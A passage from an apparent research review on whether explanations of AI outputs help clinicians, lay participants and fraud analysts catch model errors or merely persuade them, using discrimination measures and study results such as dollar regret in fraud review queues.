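Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, asked doctors about notices that describe the model instead of the patient. Their model looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and gives an answer with a confidence score. When the answer is "pneumonia", it adds a heatmap. The researchers mocked up four notices:

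- The confidence is unusually high.
- The confidence is unusually low.
- The X-ray is unlike the training data (for example, it shows a child).
- The heatmap is unusual because it points outside the lungs.

Four radiologists and four other physicians tried out the model's notices and then discussed them. Seven of the eight wanted the high-confidence notice. All four non-radiologists liked the low-confidence warning, but the radiologists were divided on it. All four non-radiologists also wanted the warning about unusual X-rays, as did one radiologist. Radensky and colleagues suggest that doctors outside radiology rely more on the model and so have more reason to want to know when it is unreliable.

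The doctors usually ignored the model after a low-confidence warning and relied on their own judgement. A high-confidence notice made some of them reconsider when they disagreed with the model. Reconsidering could correct a doctor's mistake, but two participants worried that the notice would push them towards the model's answer. One physician trusted the model more after it displayed a warning about its heatmap, even though the warning meant its answer was less reliable.

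The researchers also tried more detailed versions of each notice. The longer warning about an unusual X-ray included typical training images for comparison. No one found the images useful for this task, though three doctors thought they might help with rarer diseases or help junior colleagues. The extra wording on the heatmap warning helped three doctors but confused or annoyed several others, one of whom took it to mean that the model had reached a "brilliant conclusion". None of these notices named concepts, but the confusion shows that experts can easily misread a warning as a reason to trust the model.

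In a follow-up experiment, 33 radiologists assessed two sets of nine X-rays, one with high- and low-confidence notices and one without. They rated their suspicion of pneumonia on a seven-point scale before and after seeing the model's answer. The notices had no significant effect on how far their ratings moved towards the right answer, whether the model was right or wrong. The radiologists also weren't significantly more willing to use the version with notices.

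The high-confidence notice was popular with radiologists in the interviews but made no measurable difference in this experiment, which shows that interviews are a poor guide to what will help. The result doesn't show that model warnings are useless, though. Both versions displayed the confidence score, so a notice beside "99%" added little. The X-rays were also fairly easy. On average, radiologists had already answered correctly on seven of the eight with unusually high or low confidence, which left few mistakes to prevent. The experiment also didn't include the people who had been keenest on low-confidence warnings, because they were not radiologists.

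### Useful alerts and useful explanations

Experts can find an alert useful without any explanation. In Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, 15 specialists in critical care judged 222 alerts about patients who had had heart surgery. The system flags treatment decisions that are unusual for a patient's condition. For a decision y and a patient's condition x, it calculates

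anomaly = 1 − P(y | x)

Suppose 97% of patients in a similar condition get the blood thinner heparin and this patient does not. The probability of the decision not to give heparin is 0.03, so the anomaly score is 0.97. The next morning, the system recalculates the score for the same decision using the patient's new test results. It keeps the lower of the two scores, which prevents alerts about decisions that soon turn out to make sense. If the new score is 0.60, the alert score is 0.60, which may be too low to trigger an alert.

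The experts judged 25% to 66% of the alerts to be worth raising, depending on the type and strength of the alert. The rate was highest for the most unusual decisions, but even there about a third of the alerts were unhelpful.

These judgements are about whether a treatment decision needed attention, not whether the explanation was useful. A false alert can still have a useful explanation. Suppose a patient did not get heparin because of internal bleeding, and the system raised an alert because it had overlooked the bleeding. If the alert came with the findings behind the comparison, a doctor could see that bleeding was missing from the list and dismiss the alert in seconds. A correct alert, on the other hand, might come with a misleading reason that sends the doctor to the wrong part of the patient's record.

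If an expert sees an alert and its explanation together and rates them "useful", researchers can't tell whether the rating is for the alert or the explanation. Showing only correct alerts makes this worse, because even a poor explanation then comes with an alert worth knowing about.

### Usefulness and safety in 51 imaging studies

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 used feature attribution and only six used concepts. The median number of clinicians per study was ten.

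The reviewers recorded the results of every study that had measured an outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

Safety here means that explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions without question, so it is the outcome closest to catching errors. Usefulness is mostly measured by clinicians' own ratings. The two rows cover different sets of studies, so differences in the models or the clinicians could explain part of the contrast.

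However, a similar contrast appears within individual studies. Four of them measured both perceived usefulness and safety. Clinicians found the explanations useful in three of the four, but only one of those three had a positive safety result, while another had a negative result and the third a mixed one. In the study with the mixed result, six clinicians saw typical examples and scores for named attributes, which are much like concepts. The explanations made them more confident in the model's predictions, including the wrong ones.

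Both positive safety results came from systems that the researchers designed to make clinicians think before agreeing. One showed similar past cases and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, but neither used concept explanations.

The evidence on concepts in the review is thin. The ultrasound study by Bashir and colleagues is the only one of the six concept studies that the reviewers rate as having a low risk of bias. They automatically give a high-risk rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians, which includes the gastroenterology study and a study of prostate scans with seven radiologists. Across all types of explanation, they rate eight studies as low risk, 13 as moderate and 31 as high. (These add up to 52, one more than the number of studies.)

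Ud Din and colleagues are fairly hopeful about concepts, partly because of a comparison between studies of prostate scans. Ten radiologists rated attribution methods poorly and complained that the methods highlighted the wrong places. The seven radiologists in the concept study reported better understanding and trust, and they scored the scans more accurately than before. This is encouraging, but the two groups used different systems in differently designed studies, so the type of explanation may not explain the difference.

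Another reason is that the review wrongly cites the gastroenterologists as explicitly preferring concept explanations to heatmaps. The five doctors had no shared preference, and three of them disliked the concept heatmaps.

In 21 of the 51 studies in the review, clinicians inspected or rated explanations, but researchers did not measure any effect on their diagnoses. The reviewers counted only four studies that involved real patients in clinical work. In one of these, doctors in an emergency department did not change their diagnoses after seeing the model's predictions and heatmaps.

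### Ratings and behaviour in a prescribing experiment

Researchers can test ratings by comparing them with what the same people do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) did this with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor read 16 sepsis cases on a computer and chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's recommended doses, or the AI's recommendation with a simple form of feature attribution as an explanation.

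Compared with cases without advice, the AI's advice shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres per hour, or 85 when it came with an explanation. For the vasopressor, the shift was about the same with and without an explanation.

After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Senior doctors gave an average of 1.97 and the others 2.22. Nagendran and colleagues checked whether the doctors who gave higher ratings had chosen doses closer to the AI's recommendations when they saw explanations. They found no correlation and doubt that experts' own reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations.

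The lack of correlation may mean that the doctors don't know what influences them. That would fit a study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's explanations. The ratings could also be accurate. One doctor might find an explanation useful because it gave a convincing reason to follow the advice, and another because it exposed a bad reason and led to a different dose. Across 86 doctors, these effects could cancel out. Several participants did comment that the measurements in the explanations made little physiological sense.

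There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the experiment can't show whether a doctor who moved away from the AI's recommendation made a mistake or corrected an error by the AI. Usefulness ratings are similarly ambiguous, because a doctor may value an explanation that makes them more comfortable with a decision without improving it.

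## How to tell a helpful explanation from a persuasive one

If a model is usually right, an explanation can make reviewers more accurate just by getting them to agree with the model more often. To tell this apart from real help, researchers have to measure separately how often reviewers accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. A helpful explanation widens the gap between these two rates, while a persuasive one raises both.

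### Why overall accuracy can't settle the question

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. Without an explanation, she accepts 85% of the right outputs and 45% of the wrong ones. With a persuasive explanation, she accepts more of both: 95% of the right outputs and about 68.5% of the wrong ones. With a helpful explanation, she still accepts 85% of the right outputs but only 28.5% of the wrong ones.

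| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Helpful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 | 68 |
| Errors caught (of 20) | 11 | 6.3 | 14.3 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 79 | 82.3 | 82.3 |

The two explanations improve accuracy by exactly the same amount, but the reviewer catches about 6 errors with one and 14 with the other.

The persuasive explanation might still be worth having if errors do little harm. It leads people to accept 8 more right outputs and 4.7 more wrong ones, so it does more harm than good once accepting a wrong output is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

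An explanation's effect on accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. In the table below, the reviewer's acceptance rates stay the same and only the share of correct outputs changes.

| Share of outputs that are right | Correct decisions without explanation | Correct decisions with persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79 | 82 |
| 50% | 70 | 63 |
| 15% | 60 | 41 |

The last row matches the retailer's review queue, where 15% of payments were fraudulent. An explanation that improved accuracy in a laboratory, where the model was mostly correct, could greatly reduce accuracy in a queue where most alerts are false.

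Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a milder version of the persuasive pattern. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of AI advice that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, the share of right advice that participants accepted rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%. Their decisions became more accurate overall, but they didn't get better at catching errors.

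### Discrimination and the tendency to accept

In the reviewer example, the persuasive explanation shrinks the gap between the two rates from 40 percentage points to 26.5. The gap has to close as both rates approach 100%, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that the reviewer has become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory has a measure without this problem.

The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how right it looks. Her impressions of right outputs form a bell curve, and her impressions of wrong outputs form another of the same width, centred lower. She accepts any output whose impression is above a cut-off. Her discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, measured in standard deviations.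 The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right outputs she accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs she accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Her tendency to accept depends on where she puts the cut-off:

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

A negative c means that she leans towards accepting. These are the values for the example:

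| | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.036 − (−0.126) = 1.16 | −0.46 |
| Persuasive explanation | 1.645 − 0.482 = 1.16 | −1.06 |
| Helpful explanation | 1.036 − (−0.568) = 1.60 | −0.23 |

The persuasive explanation only lowers her cut-off. The helpful one moves the curves apart.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used d′ to reanalyse earlier experiments on AI advice. In the 16 conditions with explanations, 1,423 people made about 50,000 decisions, and the explanations had no consistent effect on either discrimination or the tendency to accept. The reanalysis included only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so its d′ values aren't comparable with those based on all outputs.

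Persuasion may sometimes help people make better decisions. Across ten datasets without explanations, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The AI was usually more accurate than they were, so accepting more of its advice would often have helped them. This is a good argument for persuasion when the aim is the most accurate decision on average, but a weaker one for checking alerts, where the organisation pays a person to find the model's mistakes.

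Measuring d′ reliably requires many wrong outputs. If a reviewer sees 20 and accepts 45%, the standard error of that rate is about 11 percentage points. If she sees only four and accepts them all, F is 1 and the formula gives an infinite value. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common fix, which replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, or 0.875 for four outputs. Many experiments include far more wrong outputs than a reviewer would normally see. This makes the measurement more precise but may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

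### What the two rates show about exam answers

Counting both rates can change an experiment's apparent result. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and few could solve the problems themselves. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

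| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

(The d′ values follow from the group averages, which is rougher than calculating d′ for each person.)

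In Palod and colleagues' study, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. It therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as two-sided arguments did. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that full reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. People who saw arguments for and against accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, so two-sided arguments are the better choice when missing an error would be especially harmful.

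Of the explanations in the table, only the argument for the answer raised both rates, although it raised the first by more. All these results are uncertain because each rate is based on only about 100 judgements. Chance alone could produce a difference of 10 or 15 points between two gaps.

Participants found the one-sided argument helpful 83.0% of the time and the full reasoning 56.5% of the time, yet they judged answers slightly more accurately with the full reasoning. Similarly, in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations, but their acceptance of the AI's recommendations did not change significantly.

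### Error verifiability

Whereas d′ describes a person's judgements, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for the explanations themselves. They call it error verifiability, and it measures how well a model's written justifications let a reader judge whether its answers are right. The calculation has four steps:

1. A rater sees a question and the model's answer and judges whether the answer is right.
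2. A rater judges the same answer with the model's justification.
3. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the judgement in step 1 was correct. For each group, they calculate the share of correct judgements in step 2.
4. They average the four shares.

The formula is

v = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

FP are the wrong answers the rater accepted in step 1, TN the wrong answers they rejected, FN the right answers they rejected, and TP the right answers they accepted. A rater who accepts everything in step 2 gets shares of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. Because the four shares have equal weight, a model can't score well just because it is usually right and people usually believe it.

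Zhu and colleagues scored seven language models on five sets of maths and general-knowledge questions. Three other language models acted as raters. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability. Here are two of the models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge:

| | OLMo2-7B | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 56.3% | 71.6% |
| Wrong answers first accepted (FP) | 0.479 | 0.073 |
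| Wrong answers first rejected (TN) | 0.844 | 0.198 |
| Right answers first rejected (FN) | 0.405 | 0.899 |
| Right answers first accepted (TP) | 0.890 | 0.988 |
| Verifiability | 0.654 | 0.539 |

Grok-4's justifications were close to purely persuasive. With them, the raters accepted nearly all of the right answers, but also 80% of the wrong answers that they had rejected without the justifications.

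The comparison doesn't prove that Grok-4 writes more misleading justifications. A more accurate model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. Some tests also had very few mistakes to judge. Qwen3 answered 97.8% of one set of 200 maths questions correctly, leaving about four wrong answers. The raters could reason briefly before judging an answer alone but had to respond immediately when they saw a justification, so some of their new mistakes may come from having less chance to reason.

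Comparing one model at different stages of its training avoids some of these problems. One stage taught Tulu3.1-8B to produce the kind of answers that score well when compared in pairs. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 65.9% to 82.2%, but verifiability fell from 0.854 to 0.823. The raters became slightly better at recognising right answers and worse at recognising wrong ones. Further training recovered about half of the loss in verifiability.

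Rewriting the justifications in a simpler, more formal or more structured style made verifiability worse on those problems for all three models tested. Making the least confident answers sound less certain usually improved it by less than 0.02. Two methods that added new information worked better:

- **Comparing answers.** A language model compared each maths answer with several alternative answers to the same question and rewrote the justification to point out possible errors. Verifiability rose by 0.024 to 0.083. This did not work consistently for general-knowledge questions.
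- **Checking facts.** A stronger model checked each claim in a general-knowledge answer, and the rewritten justification included a note beside any claim that was wrong or impossible to verify. Verifiability rose by 0.026 to 0.086.

This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. Restating the same reasoning more neatly gives the reader nothing new to check it against.

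The evidence from people is much more limited. Nineteen students judging answers to maths problems were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Their agreement with the AI raters was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That leaves plenty of room for people to respond differently from the AI raters, although Zhu and colleagues call the agreement high. An expert checking alerts might differ even more, because the raters had no outside records to consult.

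### Predicting the model is a different skill

Some researchers test explanations for simulatability, meaning whether they help people predict what the model will do. Ramaswamy and colleagues, for example, had people use concepts to guess which scene a classifier had predicted. Zhu and colleagues contrast simulatability with error verifiability, which concerns whether the model's answer is right.

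A person can be very good at predicting a model's alerts but bad at judging whether they are correct, or the reverse. Suppose a fraud model flags every order with a new phone and a new delivery address. An analyst who learns this rule from the explanations can predict the alerts perfectly, but if she knows nothing else, she can't tell which of the flagged customers are thieves, and her d′ for the alerts is 0. She might also phone a customer and find out that an alert is false without knowing how the model works.

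Being able to predict the model's output can still help an analyst indirectly. If she knows that the model doesn't use the age of a customer's account, she can look it up herself and be more skeptical of alerts about old accounts. But this only works if she knows that old accounts are less risky.

### Neutral wording can be persuasive

If persuasive explanations are the problem, neutral wording might be a solution. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied the wording. They recruited 320 members of the public to predict either whether a student had passed a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a language model's prediction. Depending on their group, they also saw no explanation or a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one. Each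 participant made 20 decisions and found out after each one whether it was correct.

The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Reliance did, but only the group with neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. The increase for persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and reliance declined when the wording became extreme. Participants also took much longer to decide after reading the extreme versions, perhaps because they found them suspicious.

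The neutrally worded explanations were therefore the most persuasive in practice. Plain wording does not protect against overreliance, and obviously persuasive wording can put people off.

In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, so people given explanations seemed less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this change, but it would explain why agreeing more often with a fairly accurate AI didn't make people more accurate. Because the analysis was not planned in advance, it is weaker evidence than the study's main results.

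### Readers miss what an explanation leaves out

An explanation can contain a mistake of its own, which gives an attentive reader a reason to doubt the output. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted such mistakes to see whether people would notice. They recruited 800 online workers and showed each of them one picture of a social situation with a short description. A model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable came with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was either clean or had one kind of planted error:

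- an omission, which skipped an important premise or step
- a contradiction between two parts of the reasoning
- a hallucination, which added a detail absent from the picture and the text

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system. The d′ column shows how well they distinguished flawed reasoning from reasoning without errors.

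| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were the hardest errors to detect. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but can notice an omission only by thinking of what is missing. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in reasoning from six AI models when no errors had been planted.

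People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read reasoning without errors. Their average trust rating was 3.12, compared with 1.99 for people who caught an error. Trust correlated much more strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) than with error detection. Park and colleagues describe agreement as the dominant influence on trust, but the correlation doesn't establish which caused the other. Someone who already distrusts AI may give low ratings for both agreement and trust.

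Tone also affected how often participants reported an error, from 40.5% of the time when the reasoning sounded confident to 47.0% when it was neutral, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include reasoning without errors, so some of the drop under a confident tone could be fewer false alarms. Without separate rates for reasoning with and without errors, it is unclear whether a confident tone makes people worse at spotting errors or just less willing to report them.

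Noticing a flaw in an explanation is also different from catching a wrong output, because a right verdict can come with bad reasoning. Park and colleagues varied the verdict and the reasoning separately, as did a study of clinicians. The verdicts in Park and colleagues' experiment were moral judgments with no objectively correct answer, only a label from the dataset, so the experiment is more informative about how people read explanations than about how well they catch a model's errors.

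### Explanations that point to evidence

The most encouraging of these experiments let people check the AI's sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 members of the public to review eight verdicts from an AI fact-checker, half of which were wrong. Each verdict came with the claim, a confidence score and two boxes that opened the documents the AI had used. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

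One group got no further explanation. A second read an explanation of the verdict that cited specific parts of the documents. A third read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, based on where the documents agreed with the claim or conflicted with it.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
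| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

Neither explanation significantly increased the use of wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that when an explanation refers to the evidence, people can notice if the two don't match, and several participants described doing this. But the explanations didn't help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, since d′ was almost the same in all three groups. The explanation of the verdict slightly raised the use of both right and wrong verdicts, and the explanation of the uncertainty slightly lowered both, but these differences were not significant.

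People with explanations did about as well as people without them while opening fewer documents. That could help a busy reviewer, but it could also be risky if an explanation misrepresents a document that nobody opens.

All three groups could read the documents, so the experiment doesn't show that access to evidence prevents overreliance. Testing that would require a group without the documents. Participants also never had to declare a verdict wrong. "Do more research" was an easy way to express doubt, but a fraud analyst who has to approve or reject a payment before the end of a shift may not have that option.

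### What should carry over to concepts

The arithmetic of the two acceptance rates applies to any kind of explanation, but the experimental results may not apply to concept explanations. The results come from lay people reading full sentences, while a concept explanation is usually a short list of findings for someone who knows the field.

Analysts would probably also have difficulty noticing what a concept-based explanation omits. JOEL's explanations, for example, would often leave out reasons for approving a payment, because it predicted them badly. A fixed list of concepts might help, because the screen can show the low scores as well as the high ones. An analyst who sees "Good customer history: 0.20" can open the account and find that the score is wrong. If the screen shows only the three highest scores, she has to remember to check the customer's history. Researchers could test this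 by giving analysts the same alerts with a full list and a shortened one.

Neutral wording may also make a concept-based explanation more persuasive. For example, "Suspicious delivery: 0.85" contains no persuasive language, but the two decimal places could make a guess look like a measurement.

Several concepts that support the same conclusion may also look like independent evidence for it. Mishra and colleagues tested something similar by showing people two assessments of a car's price, one based on its photos and the other on its specifications. When people could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the overall advice more often, even though that advice was no more likely to be right than when the assessments disagreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. An analyst who sees "suspicious delivery" and "suspicious device" might similarly count them as two separate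 pieces of evidence, even though one network predicted both from overlapping data.

The fact-checking results are the best reason for optimism. The explanations directed readers to a passage in a document, and a good concept similarly directs the analyst to a record. But the benefit depends on the record being easy to open and the analyst opening it. Participants with explanations opened fewer documents, and experts might also open fewer records when a list of concepts already seems to summarise the case.

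The format of an explanation can also change who it misleads. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where a person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Written explanations most often misled people without AI experience, who switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, while bar charts most often misled people with AI experience (59.0%). Concept explanations often combine words with scores or bars, so neither result predicts their effect.

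The effect of an explanation is even harder to predict when the reader is an expert. A fraud analyst may recognise a wrong concept immediately, which would help her tell correct alerts from false ones. But she may also check a list of concepts less carefully because it uses her own professional vocabulary, which would make her accept more alerts whether or not they are correct. Experiments with lay readers can't show which effect is stronger.

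## Experiments with analysts who check alerts

Few experiments have compared how well people check alerts with and without an explanation, and only some of those used professional analysts. Most tested feature attribution, the rest tested written rationales or other formats, and none tested concept explanations. They are still the closest evidence on what an explanation adds when a trained person can already see the case data and the model's score.

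### SHAP explanations for alert checking

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, ran two experiments with 159 people. The participants were mostly students, not analysts, but the task was close to alert checking because they saw only cases that a model had flagged and had to say which flags were right.

In the first experiment, the model flagged people likely to earn more than $50,000 a year, based on five facts about them. For each of ten alerts, 102 undergraduates saw the facts and the confidence score and gave an answer. Then they saw the same alert with a SHAP chart and answered again. They were right 59% of the time before seeing SHAP and 61% after. A further test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than just failing to find a difference. The students'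 ratings of mental effort, given on a different set of alerts, were also about the same (4.7 and 4.8 on a nine-point scale).

However, people who have just given an answer may not want to change it, which would hide some of the effect. The second experiment avoided this by showing everything at once. Its 57 participants checked predictions about pupils' maths results, with 13 facts per pupil, and half of the alerts came with SHAP. Again, SHAP made no significant difference, but the estimate is much less precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from SHAP halving the odds of a right answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

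The explanations changed what people thought about. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 people without an explanation mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw a SHAP explanation. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts for five of the fourteen alerts.

In written reflections on the first experiment, the students cited the confidence score more than anything except the facts of the case. They often used SHAP to adjust the score. One group, for example, thought a score was too low because the model had treated a capital gain as evidence against a high income. Weerts and colleagues worry about this reliance on scores because raw scores are often badly calibrated. They report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether SHAP changed how many false alerts people caught.

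### Showing similar past cases

The same three researchers tried another kind of evidence in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*. Their display finds the past cases most similar to the new one and plots them as dots, coloured by how each case turned out. This helps an analyst see how often similar alerts turned out to be real, which an explanation of why the model raised the alert doesn't show. If most of the nearest dots represent false alerts, the new alert is more doubtful.

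The program can compare cases by their SHAP values instead of their raw data. Two payments of $9,900 and $10,100 may be otherwise identical, but a model that splits payments at $10,000 could treat them very differently. Comparing SHAP values groups payments that the model scored for similar reasons.

The researchers first tested the display on a simulated user, whose belief that an alert is real is

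belief = Σ (y_j / d_j) / Σ (1 / d_j)

Here y_j is 1 if past case j was a fraud and 0 if it wasn't, and d_j is its distance from the new case. Suppose the nearest case, at a distance of 0.1, was honest, and two others, at 0.2 and 0.5, were frauds. Their weights are 10, 5 and 2, so the belief is 7/17, or 0.41, even though two of the three cases were frauds.

Ranking alerts by this belief mostly worked better than ranking them by the model's confidence on three of four datasets, including real fraud data from a Dutch bank, but it did worse on the income data. On the fraud data, it typically took about 20 past cases to beat the model, so a single similar case may not be enough.

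The simulation suggests that the outcomes of similar cases can hold information that the score lacks. It doesn't show whether analysts would use that information well, because the simulated user is a formula that never misreads a chart. Four fraud analysts at the bank, Rabobank, tried a dashboard with the score, a SHAP chart and the similar cases. They rated its usefulness 5.6 out of 7 on average, but the researchers didn't measure their decisions.

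### Three fraud analysts and a half-fraudulent queue

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. The analysts checked payments from the review queue of the online retailer that Amarasinghe and colleagues later studied. In the first stage they saw only the payment data, in the second they also saw the model's fraud score, and in the third they also saw an explanation.

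Each explanation listed, in plain language, the six features that most affected the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The features came from one of three attribution methods: SHAP, LIME (which varies the payment's data slightly and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores) or TreeInterpreter (which works only on models built from decision trees). The researchers selected the payments so that half were fraudulent.

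| Shown to analysts | Payments | Correct decisions | Frauds rejected | Honest payments rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

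The score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, barely better than a coin toss. This drop was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, as you would expect if they helped analysts see when to distrust the score, but the recovery was not statistically significant.

The analysts liked LIME least, perhaps because it was repetitive. One feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations, so it couldn't help much in telling correct alerts from false ones. The explanations also differed between methods. For the same score, LIME and TreeInterpreter had on average only 23.5% of their listed features in common.

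### The same analysts in a more realistic queue

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, who each saw payments that were new to them. There were now seven conditions with 500 payments each, and four other important changes:

- 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the real queue.
- Analysts could also escalate payments, as in their normal work.
- The main measure was money instead of accuracy.
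- Two conditions used sham explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

The money measure, called percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. With the weights used in the study, it works out as

regret = (3 × frauds approved + 0.8 × honest payments rejected) / (4 × all honest payments)

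where each term is a total value in dollars. An honest payment counts four times because the customer is expected to bring in three times its value in later purchases. Rejecting it has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The weight of 3 for an approved fraud covers the lost goods, card-company charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

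Suppose 15 of 100 payments are fraudulent, and each payment is $100. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time and has a regret of 13.2%. An analyst who misses eight frauds and rejects ten legitimate payments is right only 82% of the time, but has a regret of 9.4%.

| Shown to analysts | Regret | Average time | Correct decisions | Frauds rejected | Honest payments rejected | Escalated |
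|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
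| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

This time, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or regret compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Showing random features worked about as well as showing real explanations.

The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment. Fewer escalations therefore account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. Without the penalty, the analysts spent about 38 seconds per payment with the score alone and 42 to 49 seconds with a real explanation.

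Real explanations also made the analysts feel more confident. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME, which had the worst regret. They rated the information in the two sham conditions poorly, so they could tell that those explanations were poor, but their results were about the same.

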